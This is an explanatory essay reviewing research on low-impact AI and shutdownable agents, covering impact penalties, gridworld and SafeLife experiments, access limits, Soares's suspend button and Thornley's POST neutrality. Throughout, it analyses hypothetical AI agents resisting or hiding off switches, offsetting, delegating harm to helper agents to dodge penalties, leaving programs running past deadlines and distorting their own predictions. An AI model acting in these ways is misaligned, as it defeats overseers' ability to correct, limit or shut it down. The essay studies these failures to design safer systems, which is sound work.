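A company that wants a drug no ordinary chemist would find could let its AI search for unusual plans, but penalise each plan for everything else it would change. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the aim with a problem from Yudkowsky, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Nobody can make such strawberries today, so the AI would have to be very capable, and the requirement to do nothing else would have to keep it safe.

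Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as a task utility minus a weighted penalty:

score = task − λ × impact

The weight λ sets how much the system's impact counts relative to its task. Suppose the broom filling the cauldron can either fetch one pail of water or seize the village's whole water supply.

| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Impact | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 0.001 |
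|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch a pail | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.989 | 0.99899 |
| Seize the water supply | 0.9999 | 0.6 | 0.3999 | 0.9993 |

The broom fetches the pail at any penalty weight between about 0.0015 and 99.9, such as 1. Above that range, it does nothing. Below it, the broom seizes the water supply. At a weight of 0.001, for example, seizing the supply adds 0.0009 of certainty and only 0.00059 of penalty.

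Mickey has such a wide range of weights to choose from because a full cauldron is never worth more than 1. Suppose instead that a system scores a point for every paperclip. One plan makes ten clips with an impact of 0.01, and another makes a billion with an impact of 0.6. The small plan is better than doing nothing only if the weight is below 1,000, but at those weights the large plan scores almost a billion. The system chooses the large plan until the weight reaches about 1.7 billion, and then it does nothing, so no weight makes it choose the small plan. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the task utility to have an upper limit that the system can get close to fairly easily, and the penalty to have no upper limit.

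Designers could look for a good penalty weight by starting very high and lowering it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this is especially safe. The system might do nothing for a million steps, and the next reduction might skip the safe range. There might not even be a safe range, because news that an AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy or the development of other AI. Naiff and Goel add that designers could misjudge where the safe range ends if the system predicts long-term effects that they don't.

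### Why counting changes fails

Penalising side effects requires a way to measure impact. The simplest is to count the things an action affects, but this count is practically the same for every action. A broom that lifts a pail also stirs the air and exerts a very slight gravitational pull on every object around it, and these effects spread until they reach everything they physically can. The penalty therefore lowers every plan's score by practically the same amount and doesn't change which plan comes first.

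A penalty like this could work in tests and fail later. A system with a crude model of the world would predict that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, so it would choose the actions that affect the least. Once it had learned enough physics to predict that every action affects everything, the penalty would no longer influence its choices, and the system would also be more capable by then.

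Measuring the size of the changes, such as the total distance that atoms move, can make a harmless act look as bad as a disastrous one, because weather is chaotic and tiny differences grow until they change the whole pattern. A year after the broom disturbs the air with its pail, storms will be forming in different places than they otherwise would have, and the air will have moved roughly as much as if the broom had deliberately sent a hurricane to the next village. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger could, through the weather, delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born.

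Leaving out the unpredictable effects doesn't solve the problem either. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example in which an AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by how much mass moves, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

### Comparing the world with and without the AI

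Armstrong and Levinstein try to deal with both chaos and irrelevant detail. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter. He votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The consequences are large, but Armstrong and Levinstein count the AI's impact as low because nobody could have predicted them from the breakfast.

Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means that the signal arrives, and ¬X means that it doesn't. The designers then choose millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one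 possible set of values for all these facts, the impact is

R = the largest value, over every possible V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X)|

Suppose the only fact considered is whether there will be a storm on Friday, and the chance is 30% with the AI off. If the AI fetches a pail, it has no reason to expect that chance to change, so R is 0. If it instead seeds the clouds and raises the chance to 90%, R is 0.6.

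Taking the largest difference works badly when there are many facts. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no facts, all independent and evenly balanced. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of values then has a chance of about 10⁻³⁰. If the AI took control of 50 facts and left the rest to chance, no set would have a chance above about 10⁻¹⁵, so R would be practically zero even though the AI controlled half the facts. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the formula, and adding up all the differences would catch this case.

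They also suggest defining low impact as being hard to detect. If a man lived in 19th-century London and nobody today can tell from the evidence whether he existed, he probably had very little impact. Similarly, designers could ask how much data an ideal observer would need about the world in 50 years' time to tell, with odds of ten to one, whether the AI had been turned on. The more data the observer needed, the lower the impact.

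An AI with no detectable effects isn't much use, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow selected effects. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device recommends one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the owners announce it. The penalty then compares worlds with the AI on and off only where that announcement is made. The AI can make success much more likely than one in a thousand, but the resulting world has to look like one in which the random device happened to pick the best stock.

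### What would have happened otherwise

Designers could use the state of the world when the AI started as the baseline, or what would happen if it did nothing from now on, instead of a world without the AI. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared these baselines in *gridworlds*, tiny simulated worlds where an agent moves from square to square. The agent got a reward for its task, and a hidden score recorded whether it had also behaved as the designers wanted. The researchers scaled the results so that 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

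In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, and the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi off the belt, a problem known as *interference*. With this baseline, agents penalised using two of the three measures of change tested scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, agents scored close to 1 with every penalty, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

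That baseline, called the *inaction baseline*, failed in a world where a vase on the belt is about to fall off. The agent earned its reward by taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as impact at every later step. Under several of the penalties, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Agents with these penalties scored 0, while an agent without a penalty scored 0.98. This behaviour is called *offsetting*, and it could be much worse outside a gridworld. For example, an AI with such a penalty that cured a patient of a fatal disease would have a reason to let her die of something else.

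The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would count as a new impact. Every penalty with this baseline did well in the vase world. The agent also has to look ahead, because a vase it has just put on a belt is still intact. It predicts what would happen if it took the action and then did nothing, and compares that with doing nothing from that moment on.

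Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for measuring side effects, because it is sometimes dangerous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the AI would then not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define such a baseline for every task.

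Some offsetting is also useful. Naiff and Goel describe a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it before leaving. Under the stepwise baseline, the open door soon counts as part of what would happen anyway, so the robot has no reason to close it. They suggest the robot could compare a whole short plan with doing nothing for the same period. It would then tidy up after itself but leave older changes alone, since people may have come to rely on those changes.

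### Keeping states within reach

Designers also have to choose how to measure the distance from the baseline. One option, *unreachability*, depends on whether the agent can still reach the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down into a corner is quicker, but nobody can get it out. Pushing it to the right leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact original arrangement. Both pushes therefore get the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the quicker route.

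They proposed *relative reachability* instead, which measures how many states have become harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × sum over all states x of max[R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In another version, R(s; x) also gets smaller as the number of steps needed increases. With this measure, the agent in the box world pushed the box to the right.

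Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so it has four possible states. Breaking one vase leaves two of those states reachable, a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, a penalty of 0.75. The unreachability measure would give a penalty of 1 in either case.

But the relative reachability penalty also levels off. In a room with 100 vases, breaking the first still incurs a penalty of 0.5, because it puts half of the possible states out of reach. Breaking ten brings the penalty to about 0.999, and breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001. An agent that had already broken ten would have almost no reason to be careful with the rest. The exact calculation also compares every state with every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

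### Keeping other goals achievable

*Attainable utility preservation* measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency*. The agent's score for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, nothing)]

R is the reward for the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the future reward the agent could expect for another goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as it could. Both sums run over all the other goals. Three such goals could produce the impacts used for the pail and the water supply.

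| Other goal | After doing nothing | After fetching a pail | After seizing the water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water the garden | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Run the mill | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Keep the floor dry | 10 | 9.7 | 5 |
| Total change, divided by 30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Most of the penalty for seizing the water supply comes from the abilities the broom gains. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because they want people to be able to correct the agent. A robot that would be shut down if it did nothing can become better able to achieve almost anything by hiding in the factory. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding. Penalising gains also discourages an agent from collecting resources, which the theorems on power-seeking suggest would help with many goals.

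The other goals don't have to include what the designers want. Spilled paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve, and a broken vase does the same for every goal involving that vase. Turner and colleagues therefore expected that protecting enough randomly chosen goals would usually protect the right one too. They tested this in five gridworlds with 30 random goals and a weight of 0.67.

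| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

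In the crate world, as few as five random goals were enough. But the comparison with relative reachability isn't quite fair, because that agent used the older inaction baseline and was penalised only for losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The results are better evidence for those two choices than for using random goals instead of reachable states.

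The results depend heavily on how the penalty is calculated and weighted. A simpler version of the method compared only the immediate results of acting and doing nothing. In the off-switch world, shutdown came two steps later, so disabling the switch drew only a small penalty. With staying on as the only other goal, and the discount used in the tests, that penalty would be 1, whereas comparing the action with shutdown would make it 250. The simpler agent disabled the switch. When the penalty's weight was above 1, agents in these worlds never finished the task.

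### A larger test

Gridworlds have only a few dozen states, and each tests for one known side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, and small disturbances can spread a long way. The agent earns points for creating living cells in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are easy to damage, and the side-effect score measures how much they differ from how they would have been without the agent.

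The damage done by agents that only tried to earn points fell by 30–50% early in training, as they learned to concentrate on the task. After that, they got better at the task without getting safer. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state helped somewhat when the surroundings were still, but the agents remained far from safe. A larger penalty made them do almost nothing. In levels with *spawners*, which keep producing new cells, the penalised agents would rather destroy the spawners than let the board change. A more powerful system with the same penalty might try to keep the world as it found it.

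*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, too many for the method used in the gridworlds. Instead, an agent moved about randomly for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into a single number. Maximising that number was the only goal besides the task itself. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing that ability. The table compares it with an agent trained the same way without a penalty.

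| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |

On the second and third tasks, agents penalised for differences from the starting state caused less damage than agents trained with the new method. Nothing in those levels changes by itself, so the agent probably caused any change. But in levels with spawners, agents with this penalty usually earned no reward.

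Protecting one practically meaningless goal helped surprisingly much. Turner and colleagues suspect that wrecking a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can help detect the damage. But they couldn't explain why using four or eight goals worked worse than using one, when more goals had helped in the gridworlds. The agents in the table were tested on the levels they had trained on. In a separate experiment with a new level every time, side effects increased, though they stayed below those of agents without a penalty. Even in the best result in the table, more than a quarter of the damage remained, which would be too much if any of it were catastrophic.

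### Language-model agents

An agent that runs on a language model doesn't usually come with a table of how well it could achieve other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace that table with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing, and the penalty is the total difference between the two. The weight then changes with experience:

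new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 after a bad outcome and 0 after a safe one, α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. If α is 5%, one bad outcome raises the weight as much as 19 safe ones lower it. In tests on programming tasks and on games that record ethical violations, the rate of bad outcomes came close to α. This is a promising way to choose the weight, at least for mistakes that people can notice and survive. But the tests counted only particular kinds of misconduct rather than everything the agents changed, and because the weight rises only after a failure, the method does nothing to prevent the first one.

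### Involving a second system

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for what it becomes able to do itself. Naiff and Goel summarise Armstrong's argument that the agent could therefore avoid most of the penalty by leaving the work to something else. Suppose the broom builds a second broom that it does not control, and the second broom seizes the water supply. The first broom can do no more than before, so its penalty is very small. The penalty would also be small if the first broom persuaded a person to seize the water supply.

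A penalty on lost abilities is harder to avoid by delegating, because anything the second broom does to hinder the first still counts. But a sufficiently powerful agent could do enormous damage without losing any abilities. For example, it might smash every vase in the room if it could make new ones at any time. Measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of facts, avoid the problem of delegation, because the village's dry wells count whichever broom drained them.

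Two systems can also hide each other's impact. Suppose Mickey tells two brooms to drain a pond, and each would do the whole job if the other didn't. Each broom works out that the other would empty the pond anyway, so it counts its own impact as zero, and together they drain the pond. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each system indifferent to whether the others exist, so that each broom would calculate its impact as if it were alone and count the whole pond.

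In other cases, the same assumption hides impact. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in an example where two AIs, Alice and Bob, have to aim a laser at an asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other, and each calculates as if the other were switched off. Alice expects the laser to miss without Bob's coordinate, so she counts her answer as having almost no impact and gives it. Bob does the same, so the laser hits the asteroid.

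That is a clever way to get a large, useful effect out of two cautious systems, but harmful effects can combine in the same way. If two systems each bought half the bread in a town, each would expect the other half to stay in the shops, and the town would have none left. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that indifference to other systems is a patch for one particular problem and doesn't show that there are no other problems.

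### Can impact be measured without human values?

Much of the appeal of low impact is that designers might not have to specify everything people care about. The experiments with random goals seem to support this, but the designers had already described the gridworlds in terms of crates, vases and people. If they had also described every scratch on the floor, many of the random goals would have been about scratches. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score, so their knowledge of what they wanted influenced those results too.

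Naiff and Goel conclude from the example of the planets' orbits that a useful measure has to depend on what matters to people. But they think that learning what people consider a large impact may be easier than learning all their values. The measure has to be accurate only for small impacts, since the exact size of a disaster makes little difference. It can also use rough signs of a large impact, such as the moon disappearing. People may not care about the moon for its own sake, but losing it would change many things they do care about.

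People may also agree more about impact than about values. Naiff and Goel suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland had a large impact, though not on whether it was a good idea. Where people disagree about the size of an impact, the system could use the highest estimate. This is cautious, but one person who considers even minor changes catastrophic could then block almost anything.

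They also suggest training a model on people's ratings of impact, though another system might learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Such ratings still wouldn't settle which large effects to allow. If an AI cured a common disease, millions of people would live longer and need homes and food, and a measure that ignored values would treat this like a harmful change of the same size. Designers could make exceptions for a few expected benefits. Or they could use the measure only to show people every large effect of a plan before it starts, and let those people decide, so the measure wouldn't need to distinguish good effects from bad ones.

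### When the penalty itself gives a reason to intervene

Penalties caused the agents to take away the sushi and destroy the spawners, and they could cause a more capable system to intervene on a much larger scale. Suppose the broom's penalty uses the inaction baseline and has a weight of 1. The broom has filled the cauldron, and Mickey is about to tell the whole village about his magic broom, which would raise the broom's impact from 0.01 to 0.3. If locking Mickey in the cellar would keep the impact at 0.05, the broom reduces its penalty by 0.25 by doing so. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because by then Mickey would spread the news if the broom did nothing, so stopping him would count as a new impact.

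An unlimited penalty can also lead a system to take drastic action against very unlikely dangers. Suppose something the broom has already done has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an impact of 10¹². With a weight of 1, that chance lowers its expected score by 1,000, while a full cauldron adds only 1. If the broom could halve the chance by taking over the village, at an impact of 100, it would gain 400 overall. A stepwise baseline doesn't automatically prevent this. If the system is penalised in advance for everything its actions may lead to, the danger is no longer a reason to act later, but if it is penalised repeatedly for its past effects, it has a strong reason to control them. Designers could cap the penalty, but once a plan had reached the cap, further damage wouldn't increase it, as with the agent that pushed the box into the corner.

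Finally, the system calculates the penalty from its own predictions, so it could lower the penalty by changing how it predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that a system committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but don't find it fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to distort predictions may be stronger here than when a system can only tamper with its reward, because a system that underestimates its impact is also freer to pursue its task in the real world. In 2023, they knew of little research on preventing this, or on how a measure of impact changes as a system learns more about the world.

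## Limiting permissions, resources and running time

A penalty on impact depends on the system's own predictions about its actions. A company can also limit an agent from outside, by deciding what the agent can access, how much it can spend, when it has to stop and which steps need a person's approval. These limits don't require a definition of impact, and most companies already set similar ones for their staff.

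Suppose an online shop's checkout sometimes charges customers twice, and the shop assigns an agent to fix the fault. The table covers each limit separately.

| Limit | What it excludes | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can edit only the payment code | Changing the stock records or reading staff email | A repair that prevents double charges by cancelling every second order |
| It can spend £20 on computing | Renting a thousand servers to test every possible cause | One cheap command that deletes a year of payment records |
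| It runs for two hours | Watching the checkout all night to protect its repair | Leaving behind a small program that watches the checkout for ever |
| A person approves each release | Releasing a repair that nobody has looked at | A harmful repair that the person approves without understanding it |

The limits prevent more harm when combined. An agent that can edit only the payment code can't delete the payment records, and if a person has to approve each release, it can't easily leave a program running in the shop. The remaining risk is that somebody approves a bad repair to the payment code, which could still be expensive because all the shop's income passes through that code. Limits on access cap the damage at the value of whatever the agent can reach, so they help most when the job needs very little access.

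A limit also has to cover whatever the agent starts. Stopping the agent after two hours doesn't stop a job it has scheduled for midnight. But if its passwords also expire after two hours, anything it leaves behind loses access to the shop. Unlike a deadline in the agent's goal, password expiry works regardless of what the agent cares about.

Choosing the running time is harder. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) consider a timer that makes an agent prefer to shut down after a set period. They think it would help, but they also think there may be no period long enough for the agent to do its job and short enough to be safe. For example, an agent given two hours to repair a checkout may also have enough time to ruin it.

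Approval takes up people's time. According to Arbital, one advantage of AI with limited tasks is that it can ask its user questions before and during the work, provided it notices when something is unclear. A commenter on that entry objected that involving a person in every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical, because people would need help from AI systems to decide well, those systems would need decisions from people in turn, and the effort could grow exponentially. The commenter preferred a system that asks a person occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of the answer.

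The shop's manager can easily approve one release. If the agent asks her to approve each of 500 edits, she will probably stop reading the requests long before the end. The agent could instead predict what she would approve, but then it would be deciding for itself what she allows.

### Locks and habits

The shop can keep the agent out of the stock records by not giving it the password, or it can give the agent the password and train it to leave the records alone. Without the password, the agent can't get in unless it finds a way around the password check, whereas training keeps it out only as long as it complies.

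*The Shutdown Problem* makes a similar distinction between an agent's means and its motives. It argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and would make them less useful, because they rely on access to things like the web, text channels and robot limbs. It therefore argues that developers should look for motives that keep agents both useful and easy to shut down.

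In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky focuses more on limiting abilities. An AI with limited tasks may need only limited resources and intelligence, and it would be better for such a system never to search for dangerous plans than to find and reject them. But a general AI doesn't have one module for thinking about cars and another for thinking about planes, so designers can't simply set its ability in each area separately. By the same reasoning, an agent very good at finding faults in payment code will probably be good at finding them in the code that confines it.

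Access limits and trained habits fail in different ways. Withholding a password stops both well-meaning and malicious agents, but someone may leave a copy in a file that the agent can read. A trained habit can cover things that nobody thought to restrict, so an agent that respects the manager's wishes would ignore the file. However, the manager can't inspect a habit the way she can inspect a list of permissions, and the habit may not carry over to situations unlike the agent's training.

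Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's mathematical version of this last worry. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that lead to the best behaviour in training. They argue that in some new situations most of those functions favour staying on, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that this treats training as no guide to behaviour in new situations. A person who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone even if she has never seen one before, and current AI systems also apply what they have learned to new cases, though imperfectly.

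He is right that the assumption is implausible, but a habit of respecting limits may still fail in a new situation, particularly one where breaking a limit is the only way to finish the job. A cautious business would use both methods, withholding the password even from an agent it expects to behave well.

### Why stopping is a design problem

The simplest limit is an off switch. But the repair agent may have the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to keep people away from the switch. Designers might hope to remove this reason by mentioning the switch in the goal.

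In the 2017 talk that MIRI published, Soares tries this on Mickey's broom. The broom now has a suspend button, and it scores 1 in either of two cases:

- The button is off and the cauldron is full.
- The button is on and the broom has suspended itself.

In every other case it scores 0. One difficulty is defining "suspended" without a loophole. The broom could satisfy a careless definition by standing still while a second broom it built earlier keeps filling the cauldron.

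Even with a perfect definition, the broom has a reason to influence whether Mickey presses the button. Suppose it has a 0.9 chance of filling the cauldron and a 0.999 chance of suspending itself correctly. Its chance of success is then 0.099 higher if Mickey presses the button, so it has a reason to frighten him into doing so. If better equipment raises its chance of filling the cauldron to 0.9999, its chance of success is 0.0009 lower if he presses the button, so it has a reason to hide the button instead.

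Soares's second version makes the two payoffs equal by adding a correction θ to the score for suspension:

θ = best expected score for filling the cauldron − best expected score for suspending

In the first example, θ is 0.9 − 0.999 = −0.099, so the broom expects 0.9 whether or not Mickey presses the button. It no longer gains by frightening him or hiding anything, but it also loses nothing if the button stops working. Soares points out that this broom behaves exactly as if the chance of anyone pressing the button were zero. It would approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. It would not fix a loose wire in the button if doing so took a moment away from filling the cauldron.

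He wanted a design in which the operator can switch the system between its normal goal and suspension, the system has no incentive to control which one is active, and it has an incentive to keep its ordinary work from damaging the switch. As of 2017, he and his colleagues hadn't found a way to meet all three conditions at once.

These conditions are part of a broader idea called *corrigibility*. As Thorstad recounts, Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for systems that tolerate or assist people's attempts to alter them or turn them off, don't deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them as they develop. A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. The second broom, for example, doesn't resist the button but won't keep it in working order.

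### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) focuses on shutdown. It starts from a difficulty that he and Soares's group had each expressed as a theorem. Suppose an ordinary agent is indifferent between shutting down early and running longer. If running longer becomes slightly more valuable to the agent, it will prefer that and may resist shutdown. If shutting down early becomes slightly more valuable, it may try to get people to turn it off. The agent leaves the off switch alone only when the two options are perfectly balanced, which will rarely happen.

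Both theorems assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes, so that any improvement to one of them breaks a tie. Thornley drops this assumption. He gives the example of someone who always picks mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. The chips improve the mint, but the person still doesn't prefer it to pistachio.

He proposes training agents to treat running times in this way, so that they satisfy *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is everything that the agent does and encounters until shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, for example because it earns more money or makes more paperclips, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them is. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour.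 An agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

Outside the laboratory, resisting shutdown and allowing it both leave the same running times possible but give them different probabilities, so the agent's lack of preference between running times doesn't imply that it would choose at random whether to resist. Thornley proves that a POST agent that meets some conditions of basic competence will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives up anything it values just to make some running times more likely than others. Similarly, someone who likes five flavours equally and lets a wheel choose between them won't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the wheel.

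His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that shutdown comes late | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

A maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each running time. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent allows it, although its goal is as bad as before.

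Neutrality alone doesn't settle what to do when one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a rule that does. A maximiser would weight the utility at each running time by its probability. Thornley's agent leaves out the probabilities and picks the option with the highest value of

sum over all running times of U(option at that running time)

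Designers can set how much weight the agent gives to each possible running time, but the agent can't change those weights. Suppose the agent can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still on. If short and long runs get equal weight, taking the $1 is worth 1 in each, for a total of 2. Investing is worth 0 in the short run and 3 in the long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests. Thornley compares the agent to a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She might still save for next year, but she wouldn't pay for bodyguards.

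This improves on Soares's second broom, which plans as if nobody will ever turn it off, but it still doesn't meet his third condition. Mending a loose wire in the off switch uses resources and only changes how likely each running time is, which isn't enough reason for a neutral agent to do it. Designers could also give the agent a preference for working switches, but they would then depend on training one particular habit, which Thornley hoped to avoid.

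### Where neutrality runs out

Thornley discusses several cases where his agents would misbehave. In the mildest, an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place and accidentally covers the only off switch. Having several separate switches would make this very unlikely.

A neutral agent is also reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is shut down before the $100 arrives is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals, so on average it would get $100 by working and $3 by stealing. It steals anyway, because stealing brings in $1 more than working if it is shut down early, and also $1 more if it isn't. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is a good answer when the agent steals $2, but a poor one when its first mistake can't be undone.

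A neutral agent may also resist shutdown because surviving would be evidence of its power. Suppose an agent that resists and survives can conclude that it is more powerful than it thought, and so expects to make ten paperclips in a long run instead of two. Resisting then looks better in long runs. Thornley answers that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent prefers a token effort that raises its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points.

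An agent might also arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it will soon get either good news, meaning it could earn another $3, or bad news, meaning it can earn nothing more. Early shutdown is more likely after good news. If the agent first builds a robot that prevents shutdown only after good news, a larger share of its long runs will follow good news. In Thornley's figures, this raises the average value of a long run from $2.50 to $3.33, while short runs are worth $2 either way, so the agent builds the robot.

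If the robot costs $1 to build, the agent loses that $1 in short runs as well as long ones, and it doesn't build the robot. With these figures, it would build the robot only if the price were below about 42 cents. Thornley adds that a neutral agent wouldn't pay extra to hide what it was building, so people would have a chance to notice.

Helper agents raise a similar problem. In a reply under the online version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone does not guarantee that an agent won't create other agents. The defender argues that the easiest helpers for an agent to make are exact copies of itself, which would also be neutral, and that training a different kind of helper would be difficult and easy to spot. That seems reasonable for an agent working alone, but it is less reassuring where an agent can hire another company's AI system as easily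 as it can copy itself.

### Training an agent to be neutral

Developers can train this behaviour by rewarding variety. The agent attempts the same task many times and can't remember how long its earlier runs lasted. Its reward for a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current attempt, a is the number of earlier attempts with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

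Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the first ten runs were all short. On the eleventh run, the formula multiplies the reward by 0.59 if the agent chooses short again and by 1.69 if it chooses long. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length equally often at random and to collect as much as possible in the time available. They found that simple agents in gridworlds learned to do roughly this.

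In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training carries over to new situations by training neural networks on 976 gridworlds, each with a button that delayed shutdown, and then running them on 200 new ones. The agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where choosing between two run lengths with equal probability scores 1. They also collected a larger share of the coins available in each run than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% with one training method and 18% with another. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

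The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions offered a choice between definite outcomes. The 500 test questions were of a new kind, in which the model could give up some of its score to make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the average score but lowered the score at every running time, as in the paperclip example.

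| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The change is in the right direction, and the models had never seen questions of this kind. But a neutral agent should never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, and Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it drew its answers at these probabilities. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even when the delay left its score unchanged or improved it for every running time. The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent that can reach its own off switch would behave.

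### Is the cure worth its price?

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents much less useful. The gridworld researchers measure usefulness relative to the length of each run, so an agent gets the top score for collecting the only coin in a short run even if a longer run offered 1,000. A neutral agent chooses the short run half of the time and collects about 500 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

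Outside a gridworld, Thornley's agent wouldn't toss a coin in this way, and it would still invest for the future. The loss occurs when an agent could do more good by making sure it stays on. This hardly matters for the checkout repair, because the shop doesn't want the agent to extend its own running time. It matters more for a system that has to keep a hospital's power supply working for years.

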